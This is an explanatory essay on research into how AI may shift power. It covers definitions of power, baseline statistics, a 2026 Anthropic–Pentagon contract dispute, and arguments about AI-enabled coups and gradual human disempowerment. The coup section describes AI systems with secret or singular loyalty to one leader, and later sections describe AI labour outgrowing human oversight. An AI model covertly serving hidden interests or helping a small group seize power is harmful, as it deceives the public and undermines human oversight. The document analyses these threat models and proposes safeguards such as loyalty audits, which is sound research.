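# How AI changes the distribution of power: what research would need to establish

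## Why researchers want a field devoted to AI and power

Artificial intelligence (AI) broadly refers to computer systems that perform tasks that used to need human thought, such as writing software, translating a contract or picking out a vehicle in drone footage. Many researchers now claim that these systems are changing the distribution of power in society, or roughly, who can get what they want and who must obey. Some expect power to gather in a few companies or governments, some think people will lose it to the AI systems themselves, and others expect cheap and widely available AI to spread it.

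An actor (a person, group, company, state or AI system) has *power to* when it can bring about outcomes it wants, whether or not anyone resists. It has *power over* another actor when it can change what that actor does, including against that actor's wishes. An actor can gain one without the other. A farmer whose software doubles the harvest has gained *power to*, but may have no more power over anyone than before. An employer who starts monitoring every keystroke has gained power over the staff, even if the firm produces nothing extra.

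### The distribution of power today

A claim that AI changes the distribution of power needs a baseline. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives three figures as signs that power still has many holders. No country earns more than a quarter of world gross domestic product (the value of everything that economies produce in a year), no company earns as much as 1% of it, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies. The profile also gives figures that point the other way: more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and the three richest men in the world together own around $1 trillion.

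More recent data leave this picture roughly intact, though the figure for countries is now borderline. Gallup, the polling company, cites an International Monetary Fund (IMF) figure of $120 trillion for world GDP in 2025 and gives the United States roughly 26% of it, the European Union 18% and China 17%. Those shares are based on market exchange rates. China moves ahead of the United States at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for what money buys in each country. Statistics Times' *Projected GDP Ranking* (2026), which draws on IMF data, puts the United States $11.2 trillion ahead of China in 2026 at market rates and China 11.7 trillion international dollars ahead at purchasing-power parity. Market rates are probably a better guide to a state's ability to buy chips abroad, and purchasing-power parity to its ability to pay soldiers at home.

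For companies, Hadshar used Walmart, whose revenue of $680 billion was about 0.6% of a world GDP of $110 trillion. Amazon has since taken first place in the Global 500, Fortune's ranking of the world's largest companies (Fortune, 2026). Halverson, in *Amazon wrestles No. 1 spot away from Walmart on Fortune 500 list*, gives Amazon's 2025 revenue as $717 billion, again about 0.6% of the newer world total. Even that overstates Amazon's share, because revenue includes what a company pays its suppliers, while GDP counts only the value that each producer adds. Fortune also says that its 500 companies represent two-thirds of world GDP, but their combined revenue of $43.1 trillion is 36% of the IMF's total. For the same reason, neither figure is a true share. By market value, the largest company early in 2026 was the chip designer Nvidia, at around $4.5 trillion, more than double Amazon's valuation,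 according to National Herald's *Amazon overtakes Walmart to become world's biggest company by revenue*.

The political figure comes from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg that asks thousands of scholars and country experts to rate political institutions. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) use those ratings in *Democracy Report 2026* to calculate that 2.2 billion people, or 26% of humanity, lived in democracies at the end of 2025. They define an electoral democracy as one with free, fair and recurring elections, universal suffrage, and reasonable freedom of speech and association. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that limit the executive, and 0.6 billion people (7%) live in one. The United States lost its classification as a liberal democracy in 2025, for the first time in over 50 years.

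Bastian Herre's *The world has recently become less democratic* (Our World in Data, 2022, updated April 2026) uses V-Dem's data to show that the number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. India, with 1.4 billion people, accounts for most of the fall, because V-Dem now classes it as an electoral autocracy. The Lexical Index, a rival dataset, still classes India as a democracy, and its count shows a much smaller fall worldwide. The other approaches Herre checked also find a democratic decline in India, but they disagree about whether it is still a democracy.

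### The AI terms that the debate depends on

An AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, often many billions of them, which a computer adjusts during training on text, images and other data. *Frontier models*, the most capable ones at a given time, are expensive to train. Hadshar cites an estimate of $480 million for Grok-4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI that was the most expensive known when she wrote. Most of the training cost is for *compute*, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems, which in practice means specialised chips in data centres. A model is trained once, but every use of it takes more compute, so an actor with a copy of a good model but no chips can do little with it.

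Some developers publish a model's parameters, and anyone with enough compute can then run and modify this *open-weight model*. Others keep the parameters and sell access over the internet. A seller of access can raise the price or cut a customer off, which gives it *leverage*, the power that comes from being able to withhold something others need. A developer that publishes a model's parameters gives up this leverage because it cannot take them back.

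An *AI agent* is a system, built on a model, that works through many steps towards a goal using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Whoever can pay for the compute can run many copies at once, and writers on power call such a group of copies an AI workforce. They contrast it with human staff because large undertakings have always required someone to persuade a great many people that the work was at least acceptable. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million.

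The *automation of AI research* means using agents to do the work of the people who develop AI, such as writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. Better systems might then help build their successors faster, and a developer that automated its research early might gain a growing lead over its rivals. Hadshar treats this feedback loop as possible but acknowledges that it could fizzle out quickly.

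As of October 2026, that automation is partial. Leading developers use agents for much of their programming and for some research tasks, but people still direct the work. A few companies control most of the hardware. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Nvidia has this share of a market that AI developers everywhere depend on, even though no company in the same economy earns 1% of GDP. Chips and market shares are *resources*, things an actor can draw on to exert power, but how much power they yield is a separate question.

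### Who works on the question

Small organisations with roots in AI safety do much of the work on AI-driven *power concentration*, in which fewer actors hold a growing share of power. Researchers at Forethought study how a small group might use AI to seize a government. 80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems and lists Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the Institute for Law & AI among the groups that have studied it or taken an interest in it. EuroSafeAI and Formation Research also work on this risk. The Future of Life Institute runs a project, *AI's Role in Reshaping Power Distribution*, on concentrated control, inequality and disempowerment.

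University researchers have approached the subject through measurement. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, co-written by Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University, proposes an index of how much power developers, governments, users and other groups hold over AI and through it. Heidari and her co-authors argue that philosophers have written at length about AI and power, but almost nobody has measured it. They are encouraged by the Human Development Index, which broadened economic policy beyond income and growth, and by V-Dem.

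Another strand comes from critics of the technology industry, who focus on the present. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) argues that the push to build AI into every product already gives AI companies and their owners power well beyond what their money would buy. Researchers can check claims like this against existing records, whereas they have to judge a forecast about the 2030s by how plausible the steps leading to it are.

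Published estimates of the size of this effort are rough. Hadshar's profile estimates that "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" are working to reduce the risk of AI-driven concentration of power, with fewer doing so full time. As of September 2025, she knew of one public grant round, worth $4 million, and some private funding. A commenter from the grantmaker Coefficient, formerly Open Phil, expected the work to be difficult for "the first 50 people in this area" and hoped ten times as many would be doing useful work on it by 2027. Stead and Hobbs wrote in 2026 that "relatively few organisations" were working on the problem.

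These are insiders' impressions, and nobody appears to have done a systematic count. They also depend on defining the field narrowly. Hadshar herself says that many people in governments, law, academia and civil society work on concentrated power in general, and a count that included competition lawyers, scholars of military coups and labour economists who study automation would be far higher. 80,000 Hours ranks problems partly by how neglected they are, so a low count strengthens its case for attention, and an independent count would be useful.

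Hadshar writes in *New 80k problem profile*, the post announcing her work, that the small community studying this risk has no consensus yet on how to think about it. Some of her colleagues treat a takeover by humans and a takeover by AI systems as separate dangers, and others treat them as one. Some worry only about rule by one person or a handful, while others include unchecked power held by thousands. They also disagree about whether to fear deliberate seizures of power or economic forces that nobody steers. Those who fear seizures disagree about whether the person seizing power would be a company's chief executive or a head of state. Hadshar also found surprisingly little analysis of how AI might erode people's ability to understand events and organise in response, an effect she suspects matters a great deal.

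### What the field would have to supply

To settle disagreements like these, researchers need a definition of power, a way to measure it, a tested mechanism, and a *counterfactual*, meaning an account of who would have held power without AI or if AI had been used differently. A hypothetical example shows why each is needed.

A company sells banks an AI model that decides on loan applications. Over two years its revenue grows from $2 billion to $4 billion. In that time, parliament gives the banking regulator authority to forbid any lending model it has not approved. Has AI moved power towards the company or towards the state?

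The answer depends on the definition of power, so two careful researchers could agree on the facts and still report opposite results. Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. By that definition, the company has clearly gained power, because an extra $2 billion of revenue lets it do things it could not do before, and the regulator has gained power too. Heidari and her co-authors limit their index to power that actors exercise over others in particular episodes. On a strict reading, the revenue does not count until the company uses it to change how a bank or an official behaves, and the regulator's new authority does not count until the regulator invokes it.

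Even if they agree on "power over", they still have no common unit for dollars and legal authority. Revenue is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for power, and *The AI Power Disparity Index* repeats the political scientist David Baldwin's warning against reducing power to resources such as money, or to a single number. Counting who prevails in disputes might be a better measure. If the company and the regulator clashed over 20 features of the model and the company gave way on 15, the regulator had more power over lending models, regardless of the company's revenue. But this count would also miss something, because it leaves out every feature that the company dropped in advance to avoid a fight. Heidari and her co-authors plan to choose their indicators through repeated rounds of consultation with experts. Their paper covers the first of the ten steps in a standard handbook for building indices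 and gives no scores.

A good measure would show that power had moved, but not whether AI was responsible. To establish that, researchers need a mechanism, a chain of steps from the technology to the change. For example, a company's AI model might predict loan defaults better than bank staff can, banks might dismiss the staff, and the company could then dictate terms because no bank could lend without it. Any step may fail. If three rivals sell equally good models, the banks can switch and the company has little leverage. Researchers could test this mechanism by checking whether banks that cannot switch supplier get worse terms than banks that can. The mechanisms in the literature are longer and harder to test. In one that Hadshar describes, automation leads to a tax base made up mostly of AI companies, which gives governments less reason to look after their citizens. She calls this and her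 other economic routes "quite speculative".

A mechanism can also be real but have only a small effect. If comparable firms with no AI product grew by 80% over the same two years because lending boomed, AI accounts for about a fifth of the company's growth. If parliament had begun drafting the law after a bank failure, before anyone sold such a model, AI explains none of the regulator's new authority. The same difficulty arises with the worldwide democracy figures. In its 2021 report, V-Dem explained why it had reclassified India. That was the year before ChatGPT appeared, so anyone who compared 2016 with 2025 and blamed chatbots for the difference would be wrong about most of it.

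A government can no longer choose a world without AI, so it is often more useful to compare one use of AI with another. In the lending case, the comparison might be with a world where the regulator had its own copy of the model and could test each decision rule before the banks adopted it.

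## What "power" means, and why the definitions give different answers

In the lending example, the company and the regulator had gained power under one definition but not yet under another. Political theorists have added many more definitions since Max Weber wrote his about a century ago. Depending on the definition, a researcher has to look at decisions, at proposals that nobody dared to make, at what people want, or at the resources and rules behind all of these.

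### Winning against resistance

Who Rules America's *Studying power* gives the German sociologist Weber's definition of power as the chance that a person or group will realise its own will in a social action, even against the resistance of others. Stead and Hobbs, who base their own definition on Weber's, quote a translation that says "despite resistance" instead. This small difference changes who counts as powerful. A king whom nobody dares to oppose is powerful under the first wording, because he could get his way if someone resisted, but not under the second, because he has never faced resistance.

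Weber's definition gives no way to say how much power an actor has. Robert Dahl proposed a way in *The Concept of Power* (1957). He began with a man on a street corner who commands every driver to keep to the right. The drivers do, but they would have anyway, so the man has no power over them. A policeman who sends the same traffic left or right does have power, because he gets drivers to do something they would not otherwise do.

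Dahl measured this change as the difference between two probabilities:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B does something if A acts, and p₂ is the probability that B does it if A does not. M, from *Macht*, German for power, is A's power over whether B does it. If a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a book over the holidays, and a 99 in 100 chance if his professor threatens to fail him, the professor's power over whether he reads it is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. M is zero when A's action makes no difference. It is negative when A's action makes B less likely to do it, as when a father asks his son to stay at home and mow the lawn, and the son goes swimming because he was asked.

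Suppose a company sells AI to a government agency and objects to one term of the contract. The agency drops the term with probability 0.7 if the company refuses it and 0.2 otherwise, so the company's power over that term is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Out of 100 refusals, the agency drops the term in 70, but it would have done so in 20 of those cases anyway.

That number covers one term and one pair of actors. It would be 0.5 whether the term concerned invoice dates or autonomous weapons, and combining it with the company's scores on other terms requires deciding how much each term matters. Dahl accepted this limitation. He could get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought no one could say who had more power without first deciding to treat the students and the drivers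 as comparable.

A score of 0.5 also doesn't reflect cost. It would be the same whether the company risked 1% of its revenue by refusing or half of it. In *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Baldwin calls cost a neglected part of the study of power and points to two 1962 articles in which the economist John Harsanyi added it to the analysis.

The two probabilities are also hard to obtain. A single refusal either works or fails, and evidence about what the agency would have done without it has to come from similar contracts. Dahl had trouble even with the US Senate, whose votes are public. He and two colleagues ranked 34 senators by their influence over votes between 1946 and 1954. They had no systematic record of what each senator had done beforehand to win support, so they used the senator's own vote instead. A senator who simply guessed the majority and voted with it would have ranked at the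 top. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. A company that objects only to terms the agency already means to drop would look powerful for the same reason.

### Demands that nobody makes

Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961) examined decisions in New Haven on urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations. Different people had prevailed in each area, and he concluded that no single elite ran the city. Bachrach and Baratz, in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), objected that Dahl had looked only at issues that reached a decision, when an actor can also use power to keep an issue from coming up.

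One of their examples is a New Haven commission that never vetoed anything the mayor proposed. Dahl took this as evidence that the commission was virtually powerless. But the commission might equally have been so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would dislike, and the record of decisions would look the same either way.

The contract example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose 100 companies are ready to refuse the term. The agency foresees a fight with 50 of them and leaves the term out of their drafts. It proposes the term to the other 50, all of them refuse, and it drops the term for 20. The term is missing from 70 of the 100 final contracts, which gives a p₁ of 0.7 and a power of 0.5, as before. A researcher who can see only the open disputes counts 20 successes in 50, estimates p₁ at 0.4 and reports a power of 0.2.

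Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). In a passage quoted in Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 4 the 3rd dimension* (2013), he asks whether it is not "the supreme exercise of power" to make others want what one wants them to want. Years of work for the agency may have taught the company's staff to see nothing wrong with the term. There would then be no dispute, open or suppressed.

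It is hard to tell such a company from one that simply agrees. Lukes used a study of Gary, Indiana, where steelworkers put up with badly polluted air. Baldwin objects that Lukes assumed the workers could have had cleaner air without losing jobs. If they could not, they may have understood their interests and chosen the wages. To show that power has shaped what people want, a researcher would need to know what they wanted earlier, or what similar people want who were never under the same influence.

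In 1974 Lukes also held that power always harms the interests of the person subject to it. He withdrew this claim in the 2005 second edition, giving seat belts, teaching and parenting as counterexamples. Baldwin would leave interests out of the definition, so researchers would have to find out separately whether an exercise of power harmed anyone.

Baldwin also argues that the critics never refuted Dahl's definition, only one of the ways Dahl applied it in New Haven. The definition covers any response by B, including leaving the proposal out of the draft or no longer objecting to the term. Lukes concedes that Dahl's 1957 concept is broad enough to cover all three kinds of power, but he wants a concept that also guides research. Baldwin seems right about the definition, but the critics had a point about method, because a list of votes doesn't include suppressed proposals.

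### Abilities, resources and rules

Dahl, his critics and Lukes all look for an effect on what somebody does or wants. Peter Morriss's *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* treats power as an ability, which an actor can have without using it. By this definition, a developer that could shut off a hospital's AI system has power over the hospital, even if it never threatens to.

Morriss also separates the ability from the resources behind it. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) suspected that the United States confused the two when it armed Chiang Kai-shek's government in the Chinese civil war, mistaking the arms for power.

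An ability is harder to observe than a decision because a researcher has to ask what would happen in a situation that may never arise, for example, whether the hospital could find another supplier within a week. This can be reasonable to estimate, and nobody needs to wait for a crisis to do it. William Riker's *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* presents Dahl's definition alongside a related one, in which power is the ability to restrict which outcomes can happen.

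An actor can also get what it wants through luck rather than its own ability. For example, a chipmaker may profit from an export ban on its rival even if it never sought the ban. The political theorist Keith Dowding insists that "luck is not power", though *Power and luck* questions how much this distinction adds. At the least, the distinction is a reason not to infer who has power from who benefited.

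Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy, used the term *structural power* for the ability to shape the frameworks within which everyone else operates. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) applies her idea to AI and locates structural power in control of finance, supply chains, standards, cloud platforms and regulation. A country can adopt AI everywhere and control none of these. Its firms may gain a great deal of *power to* while foreign suppliers decide the terms on which the firms keep it.

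In *The Sources of Social Power*, the sociologist Michael Mann divides power into four kinds by source. Ideological power comes from beliefs and meaning, economic power from production and exchange, military power from organised violence, and political power from the state's authority over a territory. Unlike many writers, Mann separates military power from political power, partly because an army can turn on its government.

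*Conversion* means turning one kind of power into another, as when a company spends its profits on lobbying and gets a favourable law. Conversion often fails, so a rise in one kind of power is weak evidence of a rise in the others. Researchers can use Mann's scheme to check that they haven't overlooked a kind of power.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic and the US Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) disputed the terms of a contract much like the hypothetical one above. Anthropic refused to let the department use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the contract was worth $200 million and that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to deploy models on classified government networks.

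In January the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused two days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which relies on the later court opinion.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk under a 2018 procurement law. The department then ordered Claude removed from all its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California set aside a parallel designation made under a different statute, because that statute covers only sabotage or subversion by an adversary. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington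 upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one, as ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic said that day it was considering further review.

By Weber's definition, each side blocked the other. The department wanted Claude without restrictions and did not get it. Anthropic wanted to keep both its restrictions and its place in the department's systems, but could not. The department did exclude the company, despite resistance that went as far as the courts.

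Dahl's measure compares how likely Anthropic was to give up its two restrictions with the threat and without it. The company kept them in both situations, which suggests that the department had little power over it on the restrictions. One refusal is weak evidence, though, because even a threat that usually works will sometimes fail. The department probably had a lot of power over its contractors, since a firm that relied on Claude for Pentagon work in February had to stop using it or risk losing that work.

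By the definitions in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, the department used force against Anthropic rather than power, because Anthropic did not obey and the department carried out its threat. Bachrach and Baratz illustrate the distinction with a sentry who orders an intruder to halt or be shot. If the intruder stops because he fears being shot, the sentry has used power. But if the intruder runs at the gate and the sentry shoots him, the threat has failed to make him obey, and the sentry has used force.

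The same two writers' argument about agendas leads to a very different answer, because other developers were watching the dispute. Formosa Deportiva's story under the ABC headline quotes the California judge, Rita Lin, who found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". Judge Karen Henderson dissented in the appeals court, and MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports her warning that a contractor will now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk designation as a national security threat. If other developers quietly stop asking for restrictions, the department has gained a great deal of power that won't appear in any list of disputes. Researchers could look for evidence of this by comparing draft contracts from before and after March 2026.

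Someone using Lukes's definition would ask whether anyone's wishes have changed. After the ruling, Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, wrote that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command". If engineers who once saw limits on military use as ordinary product terms come to see them as improper interference, officials will rarely have to threaten anyone. Repeated surveys of AI developers' staff could detect this change, although the staff might also change their minds because they found the argument convincing.

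The appeals court reasoned much as Morriss would. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that the department could reasonably worry about a critical defence system failing to engage. He also mentioned tasks that Claude's restrictions had already prevented it from performing for government users. On this account, Anthropic had power over the department for as long as the department depended on Claude. The allowance of up to 180 days for removing Claude suggests that officials did not expect to replace it immediately.

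By Strange's definition, Hegseth's January order may matter more than the ban, because it changed the terms for every company that wants to sell AI to the department. In Mann's categories, the department used economic power against Anthropic, as a large customer, and political power, through procurement law. It used no military power, although it commands the US armed forces.

A researcher with all the facts right could therefore report that the department had power over Anthropic, that it had none, or that Anthropic had power over the department.

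### Definitions written for AI

Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" for the risks they study. They define AI-driven power concentration as *extreme* when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. *Entrenchment* in general means that a distribution of power is very hard to contest or reverse.

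The dispute does not meet these conditions. The department relied on procurement law, not AI, most people's position did not change, and Anthropic contested the decision in two courts and won in one. Calling the dispute a "warning shot" is a forecast about where such disputes could lead.

This definition would be difficult to apply to a live case because entrenchment depends on the future. Researchers could check whether an actor had acquired power through AI and, once they had agreed what counts as "severely", they could check for disempowerment. But they could not be sure that the actor would keep its power. In 1985 many observers would have called the Soviet Communist Party's hold on power entrenched, and the party lost power six years later.

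Researchers could instead list the ways people might reverse a distribution of power and check which ones AI has closed off. Stead and Hobbs supply much of that list when they describe what has limited rulers in the past. Leaders died, they needed generals and officials who could turn on them, states needed their people's labour, and rival countries could overtake them.

Including entrenchment in the definition creates another problem. Baldwin quotes the sociologist Marion Levy, who warned that every element added to a definition makes more things true by definition. If extreme concentration has to be entrenched to count, nobody can investigate how often it becomes entrenched. For research, it would be better to define concentration first and treat entrenchment as a separate question.

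*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) starts from the actors in society, and adds certain advanced AI systems as a fourth alongside people, the state and enterprises. A system counts as an actor because of what it does, such as making consequential decisions or constraining people's choices. The paper does not claim that AI systems are conscious or are persons. It maps how power flows among the four actors in five forms: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. The list resembles Mann's, with ideological power split roughly into control over knowledge and control over stories.

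This scheme needs no hindsight, so a researcher could fill it in for the Anthropic dispute today, but they would have to decide whose power it records. Anthropic trained Claude to have the restrictions that constrained government users' choices, and could presumably train them out again, so treating Claude as the holder of that power would obscure the company's role. It makes sense to attribute the power to the developer if the developer can reliably change what the system does. Otherwise, there is a case for counting the system separately. Dahl avoided the problem by limiting his definition to people and human groups.

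Rose Hadshar distinguishes power concentration from a *power shift*, in which power moves from one kind of holder to another, whether or not it ends up in fewer hands. Suppose 1,000 people each hold a thousandth of the power in a society. If one of them ends up with 60% of it, power has concentrated. If 1,000 independent AI systems end up with a thousandth each, power is as widely spread as before, but people have none. Hadshar thinks a takeover by AI systems, or a gradual loss of human influence to them, could leave power either concentrated or widely spread.

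The distinction is easy to apply to a case in progress, because it only requires comparing the situation before and after. In the Anthropic dispute, using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans once required the consent of both the company and the department. If the department finds an equally good supplier that sets no limits, its consent alone will be enough. On this one matter, that would both shift power from companies to the state and concentrate it. Counting the actors is harder where AI systems are involved. A thousand copies of one model are really one actor if they all follow one developer's instructions, but otherwise they might count as a thousand.

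### A definition for each question

The social theorist Mark Haugaard argued in 2010 that no single definition of power is best. He calls power a "family resemblance" concept, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for a concept whose examples overlap in various ways but share no single defining feature. Wittgenstein's standard example was the word "game", which covers chess, football and patience. Haugaard distinguishes episodic power, which an actor exercises on a given occasion; dispositional power, a capacity the actor may never use; and systemic power, the way a social system gives some actors more capacity than others. The AI Power Disparity Index, which builds on Dahl, covers only the episodic kind.

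Haugaard may well be right about the word, but researchers can still fix a definition for each question they study. Dahl expected them to work this way. He ended his 1957 article with a dialogue in which a strict empiricist proposes to give up on "power" and speak of Power 1, Power 2 and so on, one for each method of measurement. A theorist replies that the general definition is worth keeping as a standard for seeing how each practical measure is defective. For example, without a general definition, nobody could say that the chameleon's high score in the Senate ranking was a mistake.

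For research on AI, the choice of definitions might look like this:

| Question | Definition to fix | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Did a developer change a government's decision? | Dahl's difference in probabilities | Similar decisions with and without the developer's pressure |
| Have companies stopped making certain demands? | Bachrach and Baratz's control of the agenda | Early drafts, withdrawn proposals, interviews |
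| Has a government or company changed what people want? | Lukes's shaping of desires | Surveys before and after, with an unexposed group for comparison |
| Could a supplier force a hospital or ministry to give way? | Morriss's ability | Available substitutes, time and cost of switching |
| Who sets the terms that everyone else must accept? | Strange's structural power | Standards, statutes, control of supply chains |

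Researchers would have to choose a definition of power before they look at the case. Anyone who studied the Anthropic dispute first could then pick a definition that made either side look more powerful. Researchers would also have to give up on measuring total power, because findings under different definitions can't be added together. For example, a developer might lose every open dispute with a ministry in the same year that it became impossible to replace.

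## The case that AI will concentrate power in few hands

Most arguments that AI will concentrate power start from the observation that rulers and companies have always depended on many people, who could refuse to work, fight or pay. If AI systems can do what those people do, their refusal does little harm to a ruler, and they lose their leverage. Some researchers expect a small group to use this to seize power, while others expect most people to lose influence without anyone planning it.

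Both arguments are about future systems. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar said that if AI stayed at its current level forever, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the range seen in history. She expects far more extreme concentration because she thinks AI will eventually automate most or all human work.

### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

A coup is a seizure of government by a small group that ignores the legal rules for gaining office. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider AI systems that surpass top human experts in the fields that matter most for a coup, such as strategic planning. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

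1. Even dictators rely on others. Armies need personnel, governments need civil servants and economies need a broad workforce, and this spreads power through society.
2. Advanced AI will make it technically feasible to replace these people.
3. Leaders of AI projects, heads of state or military officials could gain control of the AI that replaces them.
4. Therefore a very small group, or even one person, could stage a coup, including in an established democracy.

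The number of accomplices matters because any of them might refuse or raise the alarm. Suppose a plot fails if a single participant defects, and each participant stays loyal with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that nobody defects is then 0.99ⁿ for n participants, or about 90% for 10, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000. Real soldiers watch what their comrades do, so their choices are not independent, and many plots could survive one defection. Still, a plot that needs 10 people is much easier to carry out than one that needs 1,000.

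Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors behind premise 3. *Singular loyalty* means AI systems obey one leader personally, whereas human staff might have put the law first. *Secret loyalty* means a system appears to serve the public while covertly advancing someone's interests. *Exclusive access* means only a few people can use the most powerful capabilities, for example in persuasion or weapons development.

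The same researchers propose safeguards for each factor. AI projects would enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for hidden loyalties and share frontier models with several stakeholders. Governments would oversee these projects more closely and buy critical systems from several independent providers.

A successful coup might also be unusually hard to reverse. Strikes and civil disobedience lose much of their force if AI systems can do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could also replace the people who helped him take power with AI. Davidson and colleagues think this could make his position more stable than any earlier dictator's.

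Premise 2 is demanding, because AI would have to replace nearly everyone in the jobs that a coup depends on. If a ruler automates 90% of an army and the other 10% repair the machines, the mechanics could still stop him. The argument also shows only that a coup *could* happen. For one to be likely, someone with access would have to want to attempt it, and everyone still in a position to object would have to fail to stop it.

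### Losing leverage without a plan

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a way for people to lose power that requires no plotter. They use the word *alignment* for the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, and they apply it to economies and governments as well as to AI. Condensed, their six claims are:

1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, are fairly well aligned with people today, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
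2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
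5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make it worse in others.
6. If this goes far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may even be unable to sustain themselves.

People do most of the buying and most of the work in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70% of US GDP and the *labour share*, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, at around 60%. They expect firms that delegate decisions to faster AI systems to outcompete firms that insist on human oversight. Managers who would prefer to keep human staff may then have to replace them. People would also have less reason to learn skills that AI was about to make worthless, which would speed up their replacement.

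People might grow richer during this process. Suppose total spending in an economy is 100 units a year, and households account for 70 of them. Total spending then grows tenfold, to 1,000 units, while households live on dividends and state payments and spend 140. They are twice as rich, but the share of spending they control has fallen from 70% to 14%. The paper calls this *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

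When labour's share of income falls, more of the income goes to owners of capital, who are people, not AI systems. For humanity as a whole to lose influence, the owners must also lose control over how AI systems use their capital. Kulveit and colleagues think this is plausible because AI labour may be too fast, large and complex for anyone to oversee. If the owners keep control, power concentrates in their hands.

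The economic argument is hard to test early. In one simplified trajectory in the paper, wages rise during the first stages of automation, then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages in the 2020s would therefore fit the paper's prediction and the view that workers have nothing to fear equally well.

The argument about culture depends on how ideas spread. An ideology has always needed living people to believe it and pass it on, so one that destroyed its followers' communities tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, a harmful ideology could keep spreading despite the damage it does to people. The paper's example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Posts and news stories about it entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies imitated it after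 a few lines of prompting. But people wrote and shared most of those stories because they found them entertaining, so this is weak evidence that ideas can spread without human interest.

States depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and apply the law. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence pushed rulers to extend education and political rights. They compare a future state funded by taxes from AI companies to a *rentier state*, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and can ignore its citizens.

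Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, base their argument on a comparison with the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse than more diverse economies at raising ordinary people's living standards. A government funded by oil earns little from educating its citizens, so it has less reason to pay for schools. They expect AI to have the same effect on both governments and companies. Once AI systems bring in the revenue, they argue, powerful actors will no longer gain from investing in people, and people will no longer be able to bargain by threatening to withhold their work.

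*The intelligence curse*, a short introduction to the series, rejects the view that this outcome is inevitable. It calls for developers to build technology that keeps people economically relevant, and for stronger democratic institutions.

### How losses in one system spread to others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between the economy, culture and the state can carry harmful influence as well as help keep the three aligned. Governments regulate markets and public opinion influences governments, but the tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking.

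With AI, the process might begin when a company automates its work and its profits rise. It spends some of the profits on lobbying against limits on automation and on advertising that makes AI workers seem normal. Looser rules and greater public acceptance allow the company to automate further, and the workers it dismisses have less money to lobby against it.

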